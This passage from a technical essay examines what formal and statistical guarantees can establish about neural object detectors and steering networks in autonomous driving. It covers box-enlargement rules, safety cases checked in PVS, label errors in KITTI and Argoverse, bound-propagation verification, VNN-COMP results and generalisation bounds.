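The measured factor also depends on the IoU cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the largest value from 2.261 to 4.4. The 0.5 cut-off therefore excluded at least one box that would not have covered its car even when enlarged by a factor of 2.261.

### Sharing the enlargement with the planner

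Planners usually keep some distance from obstacles, so the perception software doesn't have to provide the whole margin. If the planner adds a buffer of X metres on each side of a box that is W metres wide, the buffer contributes 2X/W to the total factor k, and the software needs a factor of only k − 2X/W.

This reduction is smallest for wide objects. In Schuster and colleagues' example, the largest car that German traffic law permits is 7 m long and 2.5 m wide. It appears widest, at √(7² + 2.5²) = 7.43 m, when its diagonal is at right angles to the line of sight. With q = 0.5 and a buffer of 0.5 m, the remaining factor is 3 − 2 · 0.5/7.43 = 2.87.

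The calculation is slightly too cautious because it uses the width of the car where the formula requires the width of the predicted box. In the theorem's worst case, the predicted box is half as wide as the car, or 3.72 m, so a factor of 2.73 would be enough. Neither factor is practical. With a factor of 2.87, an accurate box around a car 1.8 m wide grows to 5.2 m, and the planner's buffers bring it to 6.2 m, nearly the width of two lanes. If the IoU never fell below 0.9, a planner buffer of about 0.8 m would be enough without enlarging the box.

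### No label on the road and no box for a missed pedestrian

Schuster and colleagues point out that their guarantee, unlike the measured rule, doesn't assume that new data resemble the training data. This is true of the theorem, which holds for any two overlapping boxes. But applying it to a vehicle requires knowing that the IoU will be at least q for the next pedestrian, which is again a claim about new data.

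As with the zero-loss lemma, the vehicle can't check this claim while driving because it has no labels. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) gives this lack of ground truth as a reason for adding a separate monitor to its parking system. Engineers can only use labelled tests to estimate how often the IoU falls below q.

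Enlargement also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge. The IoU is then zero, and the theorem does not apply. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects and 3D detection to future work. Their proof doesn't apply directly to the rotated boxes of a lidar detector such as PIXOR, because step 2 relies on the overlap being a rectangle, and two rotated rectangles can overlap in a triangle or an octagon.

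### The argument in a theorem prover

Both rules aim to cover the label. Cheng and colleagues wrote a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose, to find out what else is needed to cover the pedestrian. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams a goal and the claims that support it. Their goal was that enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians throughout the ODD. Two claims supported it: enlarged boxes cover all labels in the training data, and the training data faithfully approximate the ODD.

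Cheng and colleagues translated the diagram into logical formulas and tried to derive the goal in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. The derivation failed until they added two more premises, although the diagram looks complete without them.

| | Statement | Part of the informal version? |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Any relation between prediction and truth that holds for every training image also holds for every image in the ODD. | Yes, as "faithful approximation" |
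| E2 | In every training image, the enlarged box covers the label. | Yes |
| E3 | In every training image, the label covers the pedestrian. | No |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. | No |
| G1 | In every image in the ODD, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian. | Yes, as the goal |

E4 is a harmless fact of geometry that a human reader adds without noticing. E3 is a claim about the quality of the annotators' work, and it was missing because the diagram used "label" and "pedestrian" interchangeably.

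In every training image, the enlarged box covers the label by E2, and the label covers the pedestrian by E3, so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian by E4. Cheng and colleagues call this result E5. E1 extends it from the training images to the whole ODD, which gives G1.

PVS confirms only that G1 follows from the premises. The file doesn't define "cover" or "enlarge", so the factors 1.9 and 1.2 play no role in the proof, and any other relation that satisfies E4 would work. The file also assigns exactly one predicted box and one true box to each image, so it can't represent a person the detector missed.

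### What the "faithful approximation" premise assumes

Written out, E1 has the following form:

For every property Behavior and all functions F₁ and F₂, if Behavior(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d)) holds for every training image d, it also holds for every image d in the operational design domain (ODD).

DNN(d) is the predicted box, and Behavior can be any relation between two boxes. F₁ can be any way of changing a box, and F₂ any way of assigning a box to an image. In the proof of G1, Behavior is "covers", F₁ is the enlargement and F₂ is the pedestrian's true position.

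E1 must also hold for all other choices, some of which have drastic consequences. Let F₁ leave the predicted box unchanged, and let F₂ again be the true position. Let Behavior(a, b) mean "there is a training image with the predicted box a and the true box b". Every training image satisfies this relation by definition. By E1, every image in the ODD must satisfy it too, so each pair of predicted and true boxes that the vehicle meets on the road must already occur in the training set. A set of 10,000 images with one pedestrian each contains at most 10,000 such pairs, and E1 is false if even one pedestrian in the ODD appears in a position that no training image contains.

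The PVS version goes even further by allowing F₂ to be any function from images to boxes. Suppose F₂ assigns one fixed box to all training images and a different fixed box to all other images, and Behavior means "the second box is the one for training images". Behavior then holds for the whole training set. By E1 it also holds for the whole ODD, so every image the vehicle can encounter must be a training image.

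Cheng and colleagues call E1 extremely strong, say they chose it to keep the example easy to follow, and leave refining it to future work. The proof needs only one instance of E1: if the enlarged boxes cover all pedestrians in the training set, they cover all pedestrians in the ODD. Assuming only this instance avoids the absurd consequences. But this instance is the step from recorded data to the road that the safety case should justify, so the proof shows where evidence is needed but doesn't provide any. A usable replacement would have to state a failure rate that engineers can measure.

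### What this means for confidence scores

Safety engineers often attach a confidence score to each claim in a safety case and combine the scores into one for the goal, commonly with Dempster's rule, which merges degrees of belief from different sources. In the informal version above, both supporting claims could receive 100%, and the rule would give the goal 100% as well. But the goal doesn't follow from these claims, because the labels might not cover the pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a combined score is only an upper bound unless someone has proved that the claims imply the goal.

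For example, suppose an assessor is certain of E1 and E2 but only 60% confident that every label covers its pedestrian. The argument then supports the goal with at most 60% confidence, while the diagram without E3 still shows 100%.

An assessor might reasonably give a score of 95% to the vague claim that the training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD. But the logical form of that claim, E1, is false for any realistic ODD and any finite dataset. The score must therefore refer to a weaker claim that nobody has written down, and it is unclear whether the goal follows from that claim.

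### How often labels miss the object

E3 fails if a label is missing, too small or in the wrong place, and all three happen regularly. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators relabelled four datasets, including KITTI, the driving dataset used to evaluate PIXOR. Annotators searched each image in three rounds, two people worked on each box, and at least eleven voted on its class. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Experts then searched 600 of the images and found that the original labels left out 41.5% of the visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. For Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

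Many of the omissions in KITTI were deliberate. Annotators left objects unlabelled in regions that the dataset marks as "don't care". Waymo's public dataset similarly has "No Label Zones", which exclude areas such as the opposite side of a highway. Many other unlabelled objects are only a few pixels tall. Penquitt and colleagues therefore also counted the errors by size and region. The following figures are for 5,984 KITTI images with 31,589 original labels. A label counts as misaligned if its IoU with the new box is between 0.1 and 0.5.

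| Objects counted | Missing labels | Misaligned labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17,371 | 5,533 |
| At least 25 pixels tall | 3,579 | 3,716 |
| At least 40 pixels tall | 944 | 1,869 |
| At least 40 pixels tall and outside "don't care" regions | 425 | 1,808 |

For tall objects, which are often close to the vehicle, misaligned labels are the more frequent problem, by four to one in the last row. Not all of them violate E3, because a label that is too large still covers the object. However, the table leaves out labels with an IoU above 0.5, which can still miss almost half of the object.

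Pedestrian labels are no better. In an earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. They first counted only clear cases: pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, outside the "don't care" regions, whom annotators recognised with high agreement. Of these, 97 had no label and another 109 had a label with an IoU below 0.5. Penquitt and colleagues put the share of missing and inaccurate labels at 18% under these conditions and at 49% with no restrictions. *AutoVDC* (2025), which describes an automated checker for image labels, reports the opposite error in KITTI, where some boxes surround objects that are almost completely hidden from the camera. E2 requires the detector to cover these objects too, even though the image shows almost nothing of them.

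#### Labels that lag behind moving cars

Lidar labels have an additional error that grows with speed. A rotating lidar takes about 100 ms for one sweep, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in this time. All boxes in a sweep share one reference time, but the laser may have hit a particular car earlier or later. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* that annotators had fitted boxes to the visible points without correcting for this difference. In one example from Argoverse 2, the box matches points recorded 30 ms from the reference time. For a car at 30 m/s, this would shift the label by 0.9 m, nine times the 0.10 m buffer that Cheng's lemma requires at the front and rear for δ = 0.01.

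Justo Miro and colleagues estimated each object's speed, acceleration and turning rate from the whole sequence and moved the boxes to where the objects must have been at the reference time. The largest displacement in the three datasets they examined was 2.5 m, and fast-moving objects were the most affected.

#### Consequences for the enlargement rules

A systematic shift in the labels is particularly harmful because the measured rule can't detect it. If the labels of fast cars are 0.9 m too far back, a well-trained network learns to place its boxes 0.9 m too far back as well. Prediction and label then match, so the measured enlargement factor is 1.0. The IoU is also perfect, so the worst-case rule wouldn't enlarge the boxes either.

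The proof can allow for label error if the error has a known limit. Suppose enlarging every label by m metres on each side makes it cover its object. Once the predicted boxes cover the labels, enlarging the boxes by another m metres on each side is enough to cover the objects. This adds 0.9 m at each end for the car in the example, and 2.5 m for the largest error that Justo Miro and colleagues found. Enlarging boxes cannot make up for a missing label. Outside the regions that training ignores, the loss also treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background and penalises the network for detecting that person.

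Label errors also distort the tests that engineers would use to support E1 and E2. Penquitt and colleagues evaluated detectors trained on the original KITTI labels using average precision, a standard score that falls with both missed objects and false detections. One detector, YOLOv8-L, scored 74.7% against the original labels and 26.7% against the new ones. Much of this drop probably comes from small objects and "don't care" regions, which the original evaluation ignores.

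Software can find only some of the label errors. One method flags a detector's confident predictions that match no label, so that people can check them. In the 2026 study, this simple method performed better than three specialised ones. On KITTI it found 62% of the label errors, and 57% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. It cannot find a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector missed. In the 2025 study, the cheapest way of having people check the boxes introduced more errors than it removed. Carefully relabelling the four datasets took 5,000 hours of work, and even the new labels have gaps. Experts reviewed 711 original KITTI boxes that had no counterpart among the new ones and judged 501 of them valid.

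### Detectors trained to cover what the vehicle sees

E3 is easy to satisfy in simulated images, because the simulator supplies the position of every pedestrian. E1 is harder to defend, because the training images then also differ in appearance from real road images. Esen and Liao used simulated images in developing SafeOD, a method for testing and training the detector of an automated valet parking system.

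SafeOD uses the safety requirement from Liao and colleagues, whose loss with intersection over ground truth rewards boxes that contain the label. Their requirement is weaker than full containment, because a vehicle that approaches a car from behind cannot collide with its front. The predicted box must cover the labelled box as seen from the vehicle and must not be farther away. The distance condition is needed because a large box 30 m ahead can cover a car 20 m ahead in the camera image, and the planner would then brake too late. Liao and colleagues later named these conditions *Uncompromising Spatial Constraints* (USC).

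Esen and Liao trained a camera-based detector for ten further rounds on simulated parking scenes with pedestrians, once with a standard loss and once with the safety loss. The safety loss led to fewer unsafe predictions at a similar accuracy. They describe SafeOD as a way to formally verify detectors, but it checks a set of images with known object positions, so even a perfect result would only be a dataset guarantee. Liao and colleagues also assume perfect labels and a prediction for every object. Their requirement therefore depends on E3 and does not address missed pedestrians.

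There is some evidence that USC tracks safety better than the usual scores do. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely different scores correlate with the collision rate of a simulated vehicle. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for the standard score of the nuScenes driving dataset, and 0.925 for a score that combines USC with the nuScenes score. Part of the combined score's advantage over mean average precision therefore comes from the nuScenes score.

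The 2026 paper also applies a loss from the team's earlier work that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the vehicle. The team added it to SparseDrive, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the nuScenes detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. Because nuScenes consists of recorded drives, the planned paths were never driven and other road users could not react to them.

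## Proofs that cover a region of inputs around a labelled example

The guarantees so far concern recorded scenes, and the safety case for enlarged boxes assumed that they carry over to new ones. A program can prove part of this assumption from the network's weights, for inputs close to a recorded scene. Such a proof covers a region of infinitely many inputs, including unrecorded ones. Its value for safety depends on which inputs the region contains and whether the recorded label is still correct for all of them.

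### Pushing an interval through a network

*Bound propagation* starts with a range for each input value and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. It works particularly well for networks of *ReLU* neurons, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

Take a tiny network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and a score s:

- h₁ = max(x + 0.5, 0)
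- h₂ = max(x, 0)
- s = 0.65 + 0.4 · h₁ − 0.4 · h₂

Suppose x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the class threshold t is 0.5. To prove that the detector always reports the object, we need a lower bound on s that is above 0.5.

1. The value x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
2. The weight of h₁ is positive and that of h₂ is negative, so the lower bound on s combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. This gives 0.65 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.25.

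The bound is correct but too low to be useful, since the score never falls below 0.65. It is too low because step 2 combines h₁ = 0, which requires x to be at most −0.5, with h₂ = 1, which requires x to be 1, and no single input satisfies both.

CROWN, a widely used algorithm, reduces this error by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. The neuron h₁ is never below x + 0.5. Between −1 and 1, h₂ is never above (x + 1)/2, the line joining its end points. Substituting both lines gives s ≥ 0.65 + 0.2x, which is at least 0.45. This bound is closer, but still below the threshold.

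*Branch and bound* splits the input range into pieces and bounds the score on each. For x between −1 and 0, h₂ is zero and h₁ cannot be negative, so s is at least 0.65. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons output their inputs unchanged, and s is exactly 0.85. Together, these results prove that the score stays above 0.5. A large network can need a huge number of pieces, because each neuron whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases.

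Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, call a verification algorithm *sound* if it confirms a property only when the property holds, and *complete* if it confirms every property that holds. Plain interval propagation is sound but not complete, so the bound of 0.25 doesn't show that the detector can miss the object. A *vacuous* guarantee is true but gives no information, like a proof that the score doesn't change when the input doesn't change.

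### Lemma 2 and the robust loss

Cheng makes bound propagation part of training. PIXOR has a backbone that turns the lidar grid into features and a header that turns the features into scores and boxes. Cheng leaves the backbone unchanged and lets every feature that enters the last few layers vary by up to ξ. Bound propagation then gives lower and upper bounds on the score and each of the six geometry numbers at every output cell.

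The *robust loss* compares these bounds with the label. At a cell with a labelled car, it is zero if the lower bound of the score is at least t and both bounds of every geometry number are within δ of the label value. At an empty cell, it is zero if the upper bound of the score is at most t and the same geometry condition holds.

Lemma 2 in Cheng's paper concerns a training scan x and a cell where the robust loss is zero. Let x′ be any scan whose features each differ from those of x by at most ξ. The detector's ordinary output for x′ at this cell then has three properties:

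- if the label of x has a car there, the score is at least t;
- if it has no car there, the score is at most t;
- every geometry number is within δ of its value in the label of x.

The proof starts with the features of x′, which lie within the ranges that entered the last layers. Because bound propagation is sound, the output for x′ lies between the computed bounds. Both bounds are within the tolerance, so the output is too. By the zero-loss lemma, the enlarged box for x′ therefore contains the label of x.

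#### Cheng's test

Cheng tried the method on a critical area of 30 m by 30 m, or 75 × 75 output cells. With ξ = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and t = 0.5, the robust loss was zero for some models trained only with PIXOR's standard loss. Cheng doesn't report how many scans this result covers, which matters because such a small tolerance is hard to meet.

The printed code also casts doubt on the result. In two of the layers it handles positive and negative weights separately, as in step 2 of the example, but in the final layer it computes the "lower" output from all the lower bounds and the "upper" output from all the upper bounds, regardless of the weights' signs. Suppose the final layer computes h₁ − h₂, and both values lie between 0.4 and 0.5. The code then returns 0 for both bounds, although the difference can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 if the two values vary independently. A robust loss of zero from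 this code therefore doesn't establish the premise of Lemma 2. The lemma is unaffected, and the code can be corrected in a few lines.

The value ξ = 0.001 is also hard to interpret on the road, because features have no physical unit. When a lidar point moves into a neighbouring grid cell, one input jumps from 0 to 1. If the backbone transmits even a hundredth of this jump to a feature, the change is ten times ξ and the lemma no longer applies. A vehicle can at least compute the features of a new scan and compare them with stored ones, an idea that some runtime monitors use.

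#### The label may no longer be correct

Lemma 2 compares the output for x′ with the label of x, so if the scene has changed, the lemma can hold while the output it guarantees is wrong. Suppose the car in scan x has moved forward by half a metre in scan x′, but all the backbone's features stay within ξ. The lemma then proves that the detector reports the car close to its old position. For a cell that was empty in x, it proves that the detector reports no car there, even if one has since arrived.

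For regions defined directly on the input, we can often rule this out. If no entry of the lidar grid may change by more than 0.01, no point can enter or leave a grid cell, so any scene in which a car has visibly moved is outside the region. This argument doesn't work for regions defined on features, because the backbone can map two very different scenes to almost the same values. Lemma 2 therefore also has to assume that every real scene with features this close to those of x has the same label, and we can't prove this assumption from the weights.

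### What programs can verify about detectors

A detector's output is harder to check than a classifier's, because a box can be slightly wrong and still acceptable. *VerifIoU* (2024) presents a method for a network that draws a single box around a runway. Bound propagation gives a range for the box, which the method converts into bounds on the box's IoU with the label.

The second step can lose a lot of precision. Suppose a label extends from 0 to 40 pixels horizontally, and the predicted box has the same height. Its left edge can lie anywhere from −2 to 2 and its right edge from 38 to 42. If we bound the overlap and the union separately, the overlap is between 36 and 40 pixels wide and the union between 36 and 48. Dividing the extremes gives an IoU between 0.75 and 1.11, although IoU can't exceed 1. The true range is 0.9 to 1, because no single box can have both the smallest overlap and the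 largest union. *VerifIoU* includes one method that bounds each arithmetic operation and another that bounds the IoU as a whole, and favours the latter.

Within the region, such a bound also supplies the missing premise of the enlargement theorem. If the IoU is provably at least 0.9, enlarging the box by a factor of 1.22 is enough to cover the label for every input there. The method doesn't yet handle non-max suppression or general detectors such as YOLO, a popular family of single-stage camera detectors.

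#### Keypoints on an aircraft

Luo and Liu verify a network that locates 23 points on a parked aeroplane, from which other software calculates the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and processes images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each region consists of all mixtures of an original image and up to four copies with a person or vehicle pasted in, so it also contains images of half-transparent people.

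The method searches for a violation by encoding the range of possible network outputs and the permitted errors as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the system has no solution, no image in the region violates the requirement. A solution is inconclusive, because the computed range may include outputs that the network never produces.

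The loosest tolerance allows rotation errors of 10° and position errors of 4 m, 4 m and 20 m along the three axes. At this tolerance, the method verifies 199 of 200 images with one pasted object that doesn't overlap the aeroplane. With tolerances ten times tighter, it verifies only 10 of the 97 images that the network handles correctly without the object. Random testing found no violation for 86 of the 97, so for most of them it remains unknown whether the network is robust. Verification is harder when pasted objects cover part of the aeroplane. With four such objects, the method verifies 65 of 126 images even at the loosest tolerance.

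Earlier methods checked each keypoint separately and verified none of the images once the tolerance was halved. Checking all 23 keypoints together helps because an error at one keypoint matters less if the others still determine the position.

#### The verification competition

Research groups compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, a competition with standard file formats and hardware. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round, held in July 2026. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

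One set of 72 problems concerns a detector based on YOLOv2. Its designers replaced the backbone with a much smaller network and reduced the input to 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, compared with more than 20 million for PIXOR. The output contains 845 boxes, five for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. A problem counts as verified if, for every permitted change to the pixels, the detector still outputs at least one box for the same object with sufficient confidence. The check is applied before non-max suppression, which could still delete that box.

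Another set, MetaRoom, concerns camera movement. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and recognise objects in indoor images of 32 × 56 pixels. For each shift or rotation of the camera, the designers computed the range of values that each pixel can take, and the verifier has to prove that the classification stays the same for all values in those ranges. α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples for six. But the movements are tiny, for example a rotation of 0.00025° or a forward shift of 0.01 mm, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

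Larger pixel changes are difficult to verify even for small classifiers. One set of 60 problems, which deliberately includes hard ones, allows every pixel to change by between 1 and 8 of 255 brightness levels. The networks in this set were trained to be easy to verify, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60.

Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in the main track. Agate made 955 such errors, partly because of a bug in how it wrote counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN made one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers had built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal that verifiers output their proofs so that a separate program can check them, which would reduce the need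 to trust the verifiers.

For larger networks, two of the tools, NNV and n2v, can also use a probabilistic method. They run the network on random inputs from the region and calculate a range that very probably contains the output for another random input. The method scales much better because it doesn't analyse the weights, but its guarantee is only statistical, so a rare input inside the region can still make the detector fail.

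### Steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) constructs regions that include images of the same road in fog, which a region of small pixel changes does not contain. The paper's networks output a steering command rather than bounding boxes, but the construction would also work for detectors.

They used the CARLA simulator to render the same view of a road twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. The region consists of all blends of the two images:

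image(r) = clear image + r · (foggy image − clear image), for r between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has only one unknown, r, however many pixels the image has. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of r into 16 pieces and applied CROWN to each.

The blends also avoid the main problem with Lemma 2. Both renderings show the same objects in the same places, so the correct answer is the same for every r. For a detector, the recorded label would stay valid throughout the region.

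#### From a steering error to a lane departure

The simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, travels at a constant 8.94 m/s (20 mph). It is 2.16 m wide in a lane of 3.50 m, so it can drift at most 0.67 m from the centre of the lane before one side leaves it. Ghalan and colleagues convert this distance into a limit on the steering error in four steps.

1. At speed v and with a distance L between the axles, a small constant steering error e turns the car at a rate of v · e / L.
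2. After τ seconds, the car points v · e · τ / L away from the lane direction.
3. It therefore drifts sideways at a speed of v² · e · τ / L.
4. After T seconds, it has drifted by v² · T² · e / (2L).

The *reaction horizon* T is the time an error is assumed to persist before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. With L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, a drift of 0.67 m corresponds to an error of 0.84°, or 1.2% of the largest steering angle.

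At positions along the route (133 on the second road), the verifier bounds how far the steering can deviate from the same network's output for the clear image. It then averages the deviations over the lap. The strength r can differ from one position to the next, and the network passes only if no combination of strengths pushes the average above the limit. Testing this by driving the second road would involve 10¹³³ combinations, even with just ten strengths per position. Computing the bound takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

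#### Results on two roads

Ghalan and colleagues trained two networks for each road, one on clear images only and one on images from all four conditions. They drove three laps with each network in each condition. The distances in the table are the largest offsets from the centre of the lane, and "refused" means the verifier could not certify the network.

| Road and training | ReLU neurons | Fog | Night | Low sun |
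|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, all four | 15,456 | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| City road, clear only | 50,944 | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| City road, all four | 101,888 | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

All four networks also received a certificate for clear conditions. Ghalan and colleagues call these certificates vacuous because the verifier measures deviations from the clear image, and in clear conditions there are none.

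The verdict matched the driving in ten of the other twelve cases. The two exceptions, one in fog and one at night, both involve the network trained on all four conditions, which kept its lane on the city road but was refused. No single strength of fog or darkness breaks the limit in these cases, but if the strength varies along the road in the worst possible way, the average deviation reaches 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found the combinations of strengths that produce these values, so the refusals don't result from loose bounds. The simulator can't render fog that changes from place to place, so no test drive could have included these combinations.

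#### Failures at intermediate strengths

On the highway, no single blend strength was worse than the full condition. On the city road, the network trained only on clear images deviated more at some intermediate strengths. Its average deviation was 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A verifier that checked only the full conditions would have certified both cases.

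This network also left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, and Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the intermediate strengths. But the laps took place at full strength, where the average deviation was well within the limit and the criterion classifies the conditions as safe. The refusals were therefore correct, but they were based on something other than what made the car fail. Nobody has driven the network at strengths of 0.41 and 0.60.

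#### How far the certificates can be trusted

Averaging over the lap probably explains part of this mismatch. If the steering is off by three times the limit to the left for several seconds, and later by as much to the right, the average is zero, but the car would have left its lane about 1.1 seconds into the first error. Ghalan and colleagues first tried the worst single image instead of the average, but this criterion rejected networks that drove without problems. The verifier also checks only every eighth steering command, or one position every 14 m, and only from the camera positions recorded in the simulator, so it does not cover the views from a car that has drifted away from them. Proofs that track how the car's own reactions change its path also need a model of the vehicle.

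The reaction horizon is another weak point. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 s based on when cars on the highway began to leave their lane, so the perfect agreement on the highway partly results from this choice. They kept the same value for the city road, which makes that road the real test. There the verdict matched the driving in four of six cases, and only one case received a certificate that wasn't vacuous. In that case, the car used up the entire 0.67 m.

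Some of the city results also depend on the exact horizon T. The limit is proportional to 1/T², so a horizon of 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s would bring the 1.01 for fog below 1. At 1.65 s, the worst combinations for the two refused networks that drove well would also fall within the limit. The deviation of 1.87 in low sun would exceed the limit even at 1.5 s, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver.

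Finally, a blend of a clear and a foggy image differs from an image of lighter fog. Suppose dense fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 10% of the light from a distant one. Fog half as dense lets through about 95% and 32%. An equal blend of the clear and the foggy image gives 95% and 55%, so the distant marking is much too visible. The night images have a similar problem. The simulator switches the headlights on after sunset, so a blend shows them at partial brightness. A failure at a strength of 0.41 may therefore occur on an image that no camera would record, and real light fog may lie outside the region.

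A physical formula for fog would avoid this error, and Ghalan and colleagues tried one. It reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They also had to leave out rain, because the simulator draws it with random elements that differ between images.

### Regions described by another network

Another option is to train a second network to generate the images, instead of blending two, and let the verifier vary the generator's inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a generator that produces camera images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. It has five inputs, of which one sets the distance to a vehicle ahead and four control the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator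 for every combination of inputs within small ranges. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12.

A similar benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Four or five inputs are far easier to handle than thousands of pixels. They also allow a far more useful description of a region, such as "a vehicle between 20 and 21 m ahead" rather than "every pixel within 1/255 of this photograph".

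The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Five numbers cannot describe every shadow, road surface and reflection in an image of 12,288 colour values, so a real photograph will almost never match a generated image exactly. Extending the proof to real photographs would require showing that each one is close to a generated image with the same distance, and that the remaining difference has little effect on the network's output. Bound propagation can address the second requirement, but the first is a claim about the world that engineers can only test on a finite number of photographs.

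The generator can also draw a vehicle at the wrong distance, since it learned what "20 m" looks like from a finite set of labelled images. A counterexample may then reveal a fault in the generator rather than in the network that estimates the distance. A proof has the same weakness, because if both networks were trained on the same wrong labels, their distances can match perfectly and still be wrong. A hand-written simulator avoids this error, but its images still differ from real ones.

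A learned description can also apply to the features inside the network. This suits *direct perception* networks, which turn an image into a few driving quantities, such as the next point to steer towards. Engineers can train a small classifier on the features of a late layer to recognise, say, a road that bends to the right. A verifier then skips most of the network and examines only the layers after that one, which makes even very large networks manageable. It tries to prove that whenever the classifier recognises a right-hand bend, and the features stay within the ranges observed in training, the network doesn't steer sharply left.

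If the classifier misses a right-hand bend, however, that image falls outside the region and the proof doesn't apply to it. The classifier's error rate on new roads is still unknown, and the vehicle cannot measure it while driving. The vehicle can check whether the features are within the recorded ranges, but the features of a missed bend can be within them too.

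## Estimating a failure rate from a finite sample

A detector could store all its training scans in a table with their labels. For each new scan, it would output the stored boxes if the table contained an identical scan, and otherwise report an empty road. This detector would have zero loss on any finite training set in which no scan appears twice with different labels, and Cheng's zero-loss lemma would hold for it. If it also accepted scans whose entries differ from those of a stored scan by up to 0.01, a region guarantee would hold around every training example as well. But two lidar sweeps of a real street are practically never that similar, so in use the detector would almost always report an empty road.

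Zero loss alone therefore proves nothing about new scans. To draw conclusions about them, engineers need either a reason why their trained network differs from the table or a test on scenes not used in training.

### Networks that memorise

Trained networks can behave much like the table. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network with 1.6 million parameters fitted 100% of the training labels both times. It classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.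 Neither experiment required them to adjust the training settings.

They also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can produce any desired outputs for n different inputs of d numbers each. The construction is simple:

1. Choose a weighted sum of the input numbers that takes a different value for each of the n inputs, and sort the inputs by this value.
2. Give each neuron a threshold just below the value of one input. Neuron 1 then responds to all inputs, neuron 2 to all except the first, and so on.
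3. Set the output weights in order. The first input activates only neuron 1, so the weight of neuron 1 determines its output. The weight of neuron 2 then corrects the output for the second input without affecting the first, and each later weight does the same for its own input.

A PIXOR scan has about 21.3 million entries, and KITTI has 7,481 labelled training scans. A network of this type with 21.3 million parameters could therefore assign any score we like to a given output cell in each of those scans.

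In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network, the number of examples and the training error were the same for true and random labels, but the error on new photographs was 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. A bound that uses only these three things has to allow for 90% error even when the labels are true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a simple class of models would have failed to fit the random labels, which counts against the classical explanation that networks perform well on new data because they are effectively simple. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, an informative bound also has to use something about the particular trained network or its data, such as how far the network can be compressed.

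### What generalisation bounds prove

A *generalisation bound* limits the failure rate on new inputs, based on the training error and some measure of complexity. We can derive a simple one by counting. Suppose the training scenes are independent draws from one distribution, and a failure is a scene in which at least one enlarged box doesn't cover its label. A detector with failure rate p gets through n scenes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). A file of L bits can describe at most 2^L different detectors. The probability that any of them has a failure rate above p and still gets through is therefore at most 2^L · e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

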